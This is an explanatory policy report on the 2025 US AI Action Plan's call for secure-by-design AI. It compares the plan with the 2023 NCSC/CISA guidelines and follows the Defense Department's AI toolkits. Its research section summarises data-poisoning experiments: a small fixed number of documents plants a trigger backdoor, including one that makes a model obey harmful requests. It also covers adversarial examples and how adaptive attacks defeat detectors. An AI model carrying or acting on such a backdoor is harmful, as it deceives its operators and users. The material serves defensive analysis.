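# Secure-by-design AI in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

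## What the 2023 guidelines and the 2025 plan each ask for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists what the Trump administration wants federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. It came out on 23 July and has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Its signatories, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, call its contents "policy recommendations" and the whole plan a "roadmap". It is not a law, regulation or executive order, and it places no legal duty on companies. Federal agencies answer to the president, so for them it works as an instruction, though one without legal penalties.

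The law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) that officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. President Trump issued three executive orders alongside it, on ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, on data centres and on AI exports. None of them was mainly about the security of AI systems. The plan remains current policy, and the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still features it above a list of executive orders that runs to June 2026.

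The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for AI that is "secure by design", meaning that its makers are responsible for security and treat it as a goal from the first design decision. The phrase comes from ordinary software. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2023), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with nine partner agencies from the United States and six allied countries, defines a secure-by-design product as one built so that it "reasonably protects" against attackers who try to get into devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies were responding to software makers' habit of shipping products, waiting for flaws to surface, and leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense.

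A related term, "secure by default", means that a product is safe to use out of the box, with protections already on and included at no extra charge. The agencies compare this to seatbelts in new cars.

CISA and its partners expected secure-by-design products to still have vulnerabilities and accepted that development might cost more. The word "reasonably" leaves much to judgement. The principles were voluntary, although Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the campaign as a step towards the Biden administration's goal of making software makers liable for flaws in their products.

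A definition about break-ins fits some AI weaknesses badly. Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker can sometimes do this without entering anybody's network, by corrupting material the maker collects from outside. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. A performance shift is a change in how well a deployed model works, caused by an attack or by ordinary change in its inputs. The White House uses all three terms without defining them. The definitions here of poisoning and adversarial examples follow the glossary that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for the US standards agency, NIST.

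### The guidelines of November 2023

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA applied the idea to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Including those two, 23 bodies from 18 countries put their names to it, among them the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and cyber agencies from Germany, France, Japan, Israel, Nigeria and Singapore. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, so some of the firms that would have to follow the advice also helped shape it.

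CISA (2023) stressed in its announcement that the guidelines cover all types of AI, not only the most advanced models. In practice, this means all machine learning but not systems that run on hand-written rules.

The agencies write mainly for "providers", meaning any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A government department that commissions a model and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider. The agencies start with providers because users rarely see enough of a system, or know enough about it, to judge its risks. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, the agencies want the provider to tell users what they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

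Three principles carry over from the general software guidance. Providers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, practise "radical transparency and accountability", and organise their leadership so that secure design is a top business priority. The detailed advice is arranged by stage of a system's life.

- Design: train staff to recognise threats, work out who might attack the system and what would happen if they succeeded, check that AI suits the task at all, and weigh security when choosing a model. Providers should scan models from outside and run them in isolation, because such files can carry hostile code.
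- Development: check suppliers, keep track of data, models and prompts, record where training data came from, and be able to go back to a known good version. Providers should also keep a list of the shortcuts they took to ship quickly.
- Deployment: protect the model and its data from theft and tampering, plan for incidents, and release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.
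- Operation and maintenance: watch the system's behaviour and its inputs, treat major updates as new versions, and share what goes wrong with others.

NCSC and its partners wrote the guidelines as a description of a provider who already follows them ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management..."). Many of the items carry a qualifier such as "appropriate", "if necessary" or "where possible", so a start-up can use the text as well as a defence contractor. The qualifiers and the lack of a pass mark also mean that two providers could both say in good faith that they follow the guidelines and differ widely in what they have done.

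### What the White House wrote

The plan's broadest statement on secure-by-design AI is under the heading "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". The White House first recommends that owners of critical infrastructure use AI for defense, then warns that AI used this way becomes a target itself. It then says that all "use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications should entail" systems that are secure by design, robust and resilient. These systems should also detect performance shifts and alert operators to possible attacks, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

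Read literally, "all use" includes private companies, but the sentence is part of the introductory text. The three recommended actions that follow are to exchange threat information, advise companies on how to respond to AI-specific vulnerabilities, and pass on information about vulnerabilities known to federal agencies. None includes an instruction for an agency to turn the sentence into a requirement.

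A separate passage, headed "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications", has a narrower scope. In it, the White House says the government is responsible for protecting the AI systems "it relies on", especially for national security, against "spurious or malicious inputs". The phrase "secure by design" appears only in the heading. Under the first of two actions, the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is to "continue to refine" its Responsible AI and Generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits, which are guides for assessing its own AI projects. Under the second, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, is to publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning the testing, documentation and monitoring that give grounds for trusting a system.

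A third passage covers incidents. The table lists the actions from all three passages and the agencies the White House put in charge of them. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI testing body within NIST.

| Action | Lead | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the Defense Department's AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Defense Department | NIST, ODNI |
| Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | ODNI | Defense Department, CAISI |
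| Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for threat information | Homeland Security | CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | None named |
| Pass known AI vulnerabilities from federal agencies to companies | None named | None named |
| Bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity industries |
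| Revise CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks to cover AI | None named | None named |
| Encourage responsible sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Defense Department, Homeland Security, ODNI | White House offices, including the National Security Council |

None of these passages defines secure by design or sets a test for it, a deadline or a penalty. "Continue to refine" is especially loose, because almost any edit to a toolkit would satisfy it. The looseness was deliberate. The plan's biosecurity section, by contrast, proposes requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also opens with a programme to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, so the drafters are unlikely to have meant "should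 entail" as the start of a new regulation.

The AI Action Plan's section on research concedes that part of what the plan calls for does not yet exist. It describes the inner workings of the most advanced AI as "poorly understood" and says that this makes such systems hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposes a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to improve interpretability, control and robustness against attack. It therefore treats robustness as both a condition for use and a research goal.

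The plan does not mention the 2023 guidelines in its text or cite them in any of its 30 footnotes. It names CISA only as the owner of the playbooks and does not name NCSC. Readers would have to look elsewhere to learn what "secure by design" means for AI, although a US agency had published an answer less than two years before.

### Where the two documents differ

Unlike the guidelines, the plan does not make clear who should follow it. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to government. Yet CyberScoop (2025), a trade publication, reported that the White House was calling on industry to adopt secure-by-design standards, while *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the think tank R Street Institute, described the secure-by-design measures as applying across the US government. The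 plan's sentence about "all use" supports CyberScoop's reading, and the passage under its secure-by-design heading supports R Street's. R Street's is the safer guide to what would happen, because the plan includes an action affecting how AI is built or assessed only for the government's own systems.

The 2023 guidelines cover far more of the AI life cycle than the 2025 plan, from the decision to use AI at all to updates years later. In the plan, the White House mentions "development and deployment" in general terms. It gives detail only for systems already in operation, where it wants detection and alerts, and for the response after something goes wrong.

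The two documents' lists of attacks only partly overlap. Both include data poisoning. The guidelines from NCSC and its partners also list prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model reads, as well as model theft and the reconstruction of training data from a model's answers. The White House plan lists adversarial examples and "privacy attacks" but never mentions prompt injection. This omission is odd because the plan also calls for giving nearly every federal employee who could benefit from a language model access to one.

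The 2025 plan goes further on monitoring than the 2023 guidelines. The guidelines ask providers to log inputs and to measure outputs so that they notice sudden and gradual changes. They say logging "could include" explicit detection of adversarial inputs, while the plan says every safety-critical system should have alerts for possible attacks.

The drafters don't address a difficulty in that demand. As Vassilev and colleagues define them, poisoning happens during training, while adversarial examples are given to a model in use. A monitor on a running system can detect a suspicious input as it arrives. But unless the model keeps learning from new data, the monitor can detect only the effects of poisoning, perhaps months later. Detecting the poisoning itself requires controls on data during development, which the guidelines include but the plan does not. How well any such detection works has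 to be tested by experiment, which the next section discusses.

Allies are central to the 2023 guidelines but marginal in the 2025 plan, which mentions them as buyers of American AI and partners in export controls but not in its security passages. US and allied agencies still kept working together. In December 2025, five months after the plan, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI joined the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK in issuing *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is equipment that runs physical processes, such as pumps and generators. The document restates the four stages of the 2023 guidelines and tells infrastructure operators to demand secure-by-design AI "where possible".

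Neither document binds a private company. In 2023, the UK's NCSC announced a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers, but the guidelines only make recommendations, and they come "as is" with a disclaimer of liability. NCSC and CISA also promised to review the guidelines regularly. The plan has more force in one respect, because a president can press his own agencies to act on it.

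### A water utility buys a fault detector

Suppose a town's water utility buys a machine-learning model that reads pressure, flow and vibration sensors on its pumps and warns staff when a pump is about to fail. A missed warning could cut off the water supply, and too many false warnings would lead staff to ignore the model.

The NCSC guidelines give most of the work to the supplier, starting before anyone trains a model. The supplier first asks whether the task needs machine learning, since a fixed limit on vibration might be enough. It then considers who might want the model to fail and what would happen if it did. Because a compromise could cause physical damage, the agencies want the supplier to treat the security risks as critical. The supplier also decides what the model may do. An attacker can do less with a model that can only advise staff than with one that can shut down a pump. If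 the model must act directly, the supplier adds a fail-safe that does not depend on AI. A simpler model may be the better choice if engineers can understand how it reaches its results.

During development, the supplier records where its sensor readings came from, what the model is for, and how it is likely to fail. The supplier also keeps earlier versions of the data and the model. If it later learns that somebody tampered with a batch of readings, it can use those records to find which versions used the batch and restore a clean one.

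Before delivery, the supplier tests the model's resistance to attack. It also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, so the utility can confirm it has installed the file the supplier trained. The supplier ships the product in its safest configuration, states plainly which security tasks belong to the utility, and provides audit logs at no extra charge.

Once the model is running, the supplier monitors its behaviour for changes and tries to tell attacks from natural drift. Replacing an old pump changes the vibration pattern and may cause false alarms, but the model's accuracy also falls if an intruder alters the sensor readings to hide a failing pump. The two events can look much alike on a chart of error rates, so the agencies also want a log of the inputs. When the supplier retrains the model on the new pump, it treats a major update as a new version and might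 let the utility try it first.

Only one sentence of the plan may apply to the utility, and even that is uncertain because the White House does not define "safety-critical" and a model that only advises on maintenance may or may not qualify. If the sentence does apply, the system in use should be secure by design, robust and resilient. It should also detect the fall in accuracy after the pump change and raise an alert if somebody appears to be feeding it false readings. The plan leaves open how large a fall should count, who answers the alert, and whether the supplier or the utility pays. Cost is an obstacle, since the White House notes that many infrastructure owners have "limited financial resources".

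The December 2025 guidance adds much of the detail on what buyers should do. CISA and its partners advise operators to write contracts that require the vendor to explain what AI the product contains, disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. Operators should also set thresholds at which they fall back on equipment without AI, and prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it.

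Some of this advice can conflict with the 2023 guidelines. CISA tells operators to keep sensitive data away from outside parties and to ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the vendor. A utility that follows this advice may cut its supplier off from the readings the supplier needs for monitoring. The utility then has to do the monitoring itself, though secure by design was supposed to relieve it of such work.

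The guidance includes a worked case close to this one, in which a fictional organisation wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The organisation's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. Its security requirements are vaguer. It must protect its data and log any access or changes, and erroneous alarms should be "rare", but the guidance gives no figure for how often the system should catch an attack. For monitoring a similar predictive-maintenance system, the agencies suggest a statistical check for outliers in predicted downtime, a live dashboard, a log of every input and output, and regular red teaming.

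CISA and its partners also note that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, not industrial equipment, so a utility that wanted to test a supplier's claim would find few standards made for its own machinery. All actions under the guidance are voluntary. If the supplier refuses the contract terms, nothing in the three documents requires it to accept them.

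## What experiments show about data poisoning and adversarial attacks

The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for AI in safety-critical work to resist attacks and warn its operators of them. Developers can make models harder to attack and can catch some attempts. But experiments so far give little reason to think anyone can do either reliably against an attacker who knows the defences.

### Planting a backdoor

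A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker plants one by slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour, and the model learns that pairing the same way it learns everything else. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they train on so much text that few attackers could write 0.1% of it.

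*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

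The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The researchers taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

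Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model, and the team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted. The attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since someone who can guarantee that one web page is included can make that page longer.

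The study is therefore good evidence that a large training set gives little protection by itself, but weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a commercial model this way.

### Why checking a sample of the data fails

Suppose a developer has staff read a random sample of its training data to check for poisoning. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or word fragments. If ordinary documents were about as long, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Staff who read 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and they would have to read about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance.

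Some poisoned training data looks harmless even to a reader who sees all of it, so software that scans every example may miss it, though it would probably catch gibberish. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 harmless lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not.

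The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The proposed explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot tell which one goes with German and tends to link German to the task. The harmless lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the harmless lists with general instructions, the effect disappeared.

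They found the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger, a small white patch, fooled the classifier on 9.8% of digits of kinds the researchers had never poisoned, and on 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean digits. The language-model experiments used only two small models, and in nearly all of them the team trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The team did not test poisoning during a language model's initial training, the stage at which Souly and colleagues did their largest experiments.

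A batch of data can pass every test on its own and still create a backdoor later, so a developer can't clear a supplier's data just by training a trial model on it and finding nothing wrong. The developer would have to repeat the trial with the mixture it plans to use, and again when the mixture changes. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where each example came from, such as unusual templates, but they have not tested this.

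Other defences also depend on assumptions about the attacker. In their 2025 survey for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning the training data works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, something a careful attacker avoids. Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger generally assume that it is a fixed pattern. One defence guarantees that a few bad examples can affect only a few votes, because the developer splits the data, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote. Such methods were still hard to apply to very large language models when the survey came out.

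This makes it more valuable to keep records of where data came from, as the 2023 guidelines recommend. These records help less with data from the web, since many large datasets are lists of links to files that other people host and can change.

Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. The NIST survey lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, as well as attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from outside data after release. A model trained once on its maker's own sensor data is a much harder target.

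### What a robustness guarantee covers

Attackers can create adversarial examples without access to the training data. An image classifier in effect draws boundaries between categories in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. With so many dimensions, tiny changes that are each invisible can add up and push an image across a boundary. Researchers have made classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs, and altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane.

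Most proposed defences have failed under serious attack. Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds that have withstood attacks better. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training data, which usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs somewhat. Formal verification proves mathematically that changing an input within set limits cannot change a network's answer, but it requires a lot of computation and scales badly to large networks. Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for much larger networks.

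Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard version of the smoothing guarantee. The method takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. The guaranteed radius is:

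R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is how far an attacker can move the input without changing the answer. To measure the distance, square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or roughly how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that the classifier picks the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it picks the runner-up.
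- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. More noise raises R only if the classifier still recognises the noisy images. Developers estimate the two probabilities by running the classifier many times, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

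A radius of 0.64 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each one by only about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 17, roughly 27 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee doesn't cover the sticker, and it generally doesn't cover turning the sign or viewing it from another angle. It also doesn't protect against poisoning, because a backdoored classifier can provably give the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius.

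On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. For the rest, the classifier's answer was wrong or lacked that guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that adapted smoothing to differently shaped regions or proved limits on what it can do. By March 2025, researchers had also combined smoothing with image-generating models that remove the noise before classification. Vassilev and colleagues still described it as an open problem to resist such attacks while keeping accuracy.

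### Detecting an attack on a running system

An alarm might limit the damage from attacks that a model can't resist, but it has to distinguish them from ordinary drift. *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes that much past work on robustness dealt with this kind of natural change. Drift tends to affect many inputs at once and often has a known cause, such as a new pump at the water utility, whereas an attack may affect a single input and leave average accuracy unchanged.

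Tracking accuracy will therefore reveal drift, and usually crude poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but it won't reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. Looking for unfamiliar inputs also has limits, because an adversarial example can closely resemble normal data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that reliable detection is impossible where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

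Operators often retrain attack detectors for industrial equipment on recent readings to keep up with changes in the plant. An intruder who can feed in false readings during retraining can train the detector to treat them as normal.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile inputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag on average 0.95 hostile ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alert in 1,050 is real. If the water utility's pump model took one reading a second, staff would get about 860 false alerts a day and would soon stop checking them.

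Cutting false alarms to 0.01% would make about 1 alert in 12 real. Adding a second, equally good detector and having staff act only when both agreed would work about as well if the two made their mistakes independently. If both were trained on the same data, their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent.

Another option is to check only suspicious inputs. The NIST survey describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or 1 in 46. At that rate, about two out of three alerts from the detector in the example above would be correct. However, the analysts never see attacks that make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

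Operators can also reduce the work each alert creates. The pump system could take another reading, compare it with a second sensor or fall back on a fixed vibration limit before alerting staff. These steps are easier for a pump than for a vehicle at speed.

All these figures apply only to attackers who do not adapt. The security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later team led by Florian Tramèr defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. Tramèr also proved that detecting adversarial examples is in general as hard as building a classifier that resists them. The plan's demand for alerts is therefore no easier to meet than its demand for robustness, at least against adversarial examples.

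### Conventional code can have proofs

Progress on ordinary software has been faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

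The proofs cover 239 entry points used for automated testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, on a modelled computer, the test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. This guarantee is narrow, but it includes inputs that no attacker has thought of yet.

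Unlike "no memory errors", "recognises a stop sign" has no exact definition, because nobody can write down which of all possible images show one. Developers use machine learning for the tasks they can't specify in code. A robustness proof avoids the need for a definition by showing only that an answer stays the same near a given input, not that the answer is right. Faster automated proving may help with the computation needed to verify large networks, which was a major obstacle in 2025, but it won't define what counts as a right answer.

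An AI product contains a lot of conventional code, such as the software that loads the model and reads its inputs. Proofs about that code could rule out some break-ins, but they would not show whether the model itself has a backdoor.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data. An enemy may know little about the model and have to fool it from a distance, in bad weather, while the target moves. A laboratory success therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an enemy could exploit it.

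Laboratory tests can also make a system look safer than it is. A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one, and real attackers don't always use the methods that researchers study. In the phishing case, attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best possible change. Adding sensors doesn't guarantee protection either. Vassilev and colleagues report that tampering with one type of input can mislead a model that combines several types, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several types at once.

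DARPA set up SABER to build a team that tests this outside the laboratory by attacking military AI as an enemy might. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two targets: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (laser distance sensing), and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers must consider effects on multiple sensors. They get varying amounts of information about the systems, so DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

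AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reported that SABER would begin with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems and said the military lacked effective ways to assess the AI it had already deployed. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises.

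## The Defense Department's toolkits and what has happened to them

Until research such as SABER produces tested methods, Defense Department staff who build or buy AI have to rely on written guidance about what to check. Under the 2025 plan, the department is to keep refining that guidance, which includes two public toolkits. Both are from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work. The Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit came out in November 2023, and the GenAI Toolkit, for systems that generate text, images or code, followed in December 2024.

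There is no public sign that CDAO has revised either toolkit since the plan came out. In the same period, the department moved CDAO down a level in its hierarchy, left most of the office's Responsible AI posts empty, and adopted a strategy that puts speed first.

### From five principles to a toolkit

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, which its *Responsible AI Toolkit* reproduces. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "reliable" principle covers security and commits the department to testing the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of its AI throughout each system's life. The "governable" principle is also relevant to security because it means that staff can switch off a system that misbehaves.

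Principles this broad don't specify what an engineer should test. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the department set six priority areas, or "tenets", in May 2021 for putting the principles into practice. In 2022 it published an implementation pathway with 64 "lines of effort", pieces of work assigned to particular offices.

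The RAI Toolkit was one of the pathway's main products. It combines a long list of questions about a project with a list of software tools and documents for answering them. Tags on each question show who is responsible for answering it, from the programme manager to the cybersecurity staff.

CDAO called the 2023 release a minimum viable product, meaning a first version that is just good enough to use. Most of the listed tools were open-source examples, which the office hoped to replace with tools made for the department. It also promised benchmarks and test measures for common kinds of model, and a way to track who is accountable at each checkpoint. These promises are a better standard for judging refinement than anything in the plan. A new edition with benchmarks would be a real improvement, unlike one that only reworded a few questions.

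The GenAI Toolkit followed on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) said the new toolkit shared its structure and much of its content with the RAI Toolkit. CDAO added or changed questions to suit generative AI, added 33 tools and a prescreening guide, and promised regular updates.

### Taking a project through the stages

Suppose an Air Force unit wants a language model to answer mechanics' questions from stored aircraft maintenance records. The stages below are CDAO's, but the maintenance details are illustrative.

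- Prescreening: the team asks whether it needs generative AI at all. A search tool that returns the original record can't invent a repair procedure.
- Set Foundations: the team works out which laws and policies apply and what could go wrong. It writes each risk as a short "statement of concern" that stays with the project. One might be that somebody plants a false record and the model then recommends an unsafe repair.
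- Hone Operationalizations: the team turns each concern into something it can measure, such as how often the model repeats a planted falsehood.
- Improve & Innovate: the team reduces the risks, perhaps by limiting who can add records and by showing mechanics the source of each answer.
- Evaluate Progress: the team tests the system against those measures. Here testers could plant false records themselves.
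- Log for Traceability: the team checks that its documents are in order, so that other people can trace the data sources and design decisions.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: once mechanics are using the system, the team watches for a fall in performance.

CDAO advises teams to start early and return to the questions throughout a system's life. A team that retrains its model or adds a large batch of records would therefore go back to the earlier stages. If the model starts giving dangerous advice, the "governable" principle requires that staff be able to withdraw it.

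Some questions are labeled "gate", and CDAO recommends that a project answer them before moving on. Each project sets its own thresholds because its staff know the use best, which makes sense in a department that uses AI for both office work and finding targets. But two teams can then pass the same gate with very different evidence, and the people setting the thresholds may be under pressure to finish.

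Experiments have shown that detection has limits, and these apply to the toolkit's monitoring stage. A team could monitor performance exactly as CDAO advises and still miss a backdoor. The toolkit also suggests software that flags inputs unlike the training data, but the software can miss adversarial examples.

Nobody has to use the toolkits. At the launch, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) described a "voluntary process", and the RAI Toolkit's own introduction disclaims any "legal or policy authority". A busy team's best reason to complete a toolkit is that a reviewer may want the evidence. The paperwork can help a team get through legal review and obtain an authorization to operate, the formal permission to run a system on the department's networks. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires projects to show how they will stay consistent with the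 ethical principles and the 2022 pathway, and a completed toolkit is one way to do so.

### No public sign of a new edition

In late June 2026, nearly a year after the plan, CDAO's *Resources* page still listed version 1.0 of the GenAI Toolkit as the newest toolkit, and nothing on the page was dated later than January 2025. In September, CDAO's *Responsible AI* page referred readers to the same two toolkits and did not mention a revision. But the department had not dropped them. In July, CDAO's self-assessment page, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, still included a question about whether teams were making effective use of the RAI Toolkit.

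The resource list is weak evidence on its own. It marked every item as "New", including some from May 2023, so nobody seems to have maintained it closely. CDAO staff may have changed the web version of the RAI Toolkit without announcing it, or revised internal copies. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of the office's budget, lists pilots and validation exercises for the RAI Toolkit among the aims for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, along with new tools for AI assurance. These are only plans, but any of that work would arguably count as "continuing to refine".

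The toolkits became harder to track in November 2026, when the department moved CDAO's public resources to a new website, si.mil. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), did not mention the toolkits. It is not known whether the copies on the new site differ from the old ones.

### The office that owns the toolkits

Until August 2025, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The department then placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could bury the department's AI efforts, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, told the outlet that the move was instead letting CDAO work much faster. Mapes was talking about delivering AI, and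 an office can deliver more of it while paying less attention to guidance on checking it.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, published in the trade publication DefenseScoop, that the new wording does not alter existing AI rules. But the office's redesigned website named only Mapes and the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and Pentagon spokespeople would not provide a current organisation chart, so a contractor with a question about the toolkits can no longer look up who is responsible for them.

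### The January 2026 strategy

The largest change in policy came on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes the memorandum's orders as "aligned with" the AI Action Plan. The memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including software agents for planning battles and a service that gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

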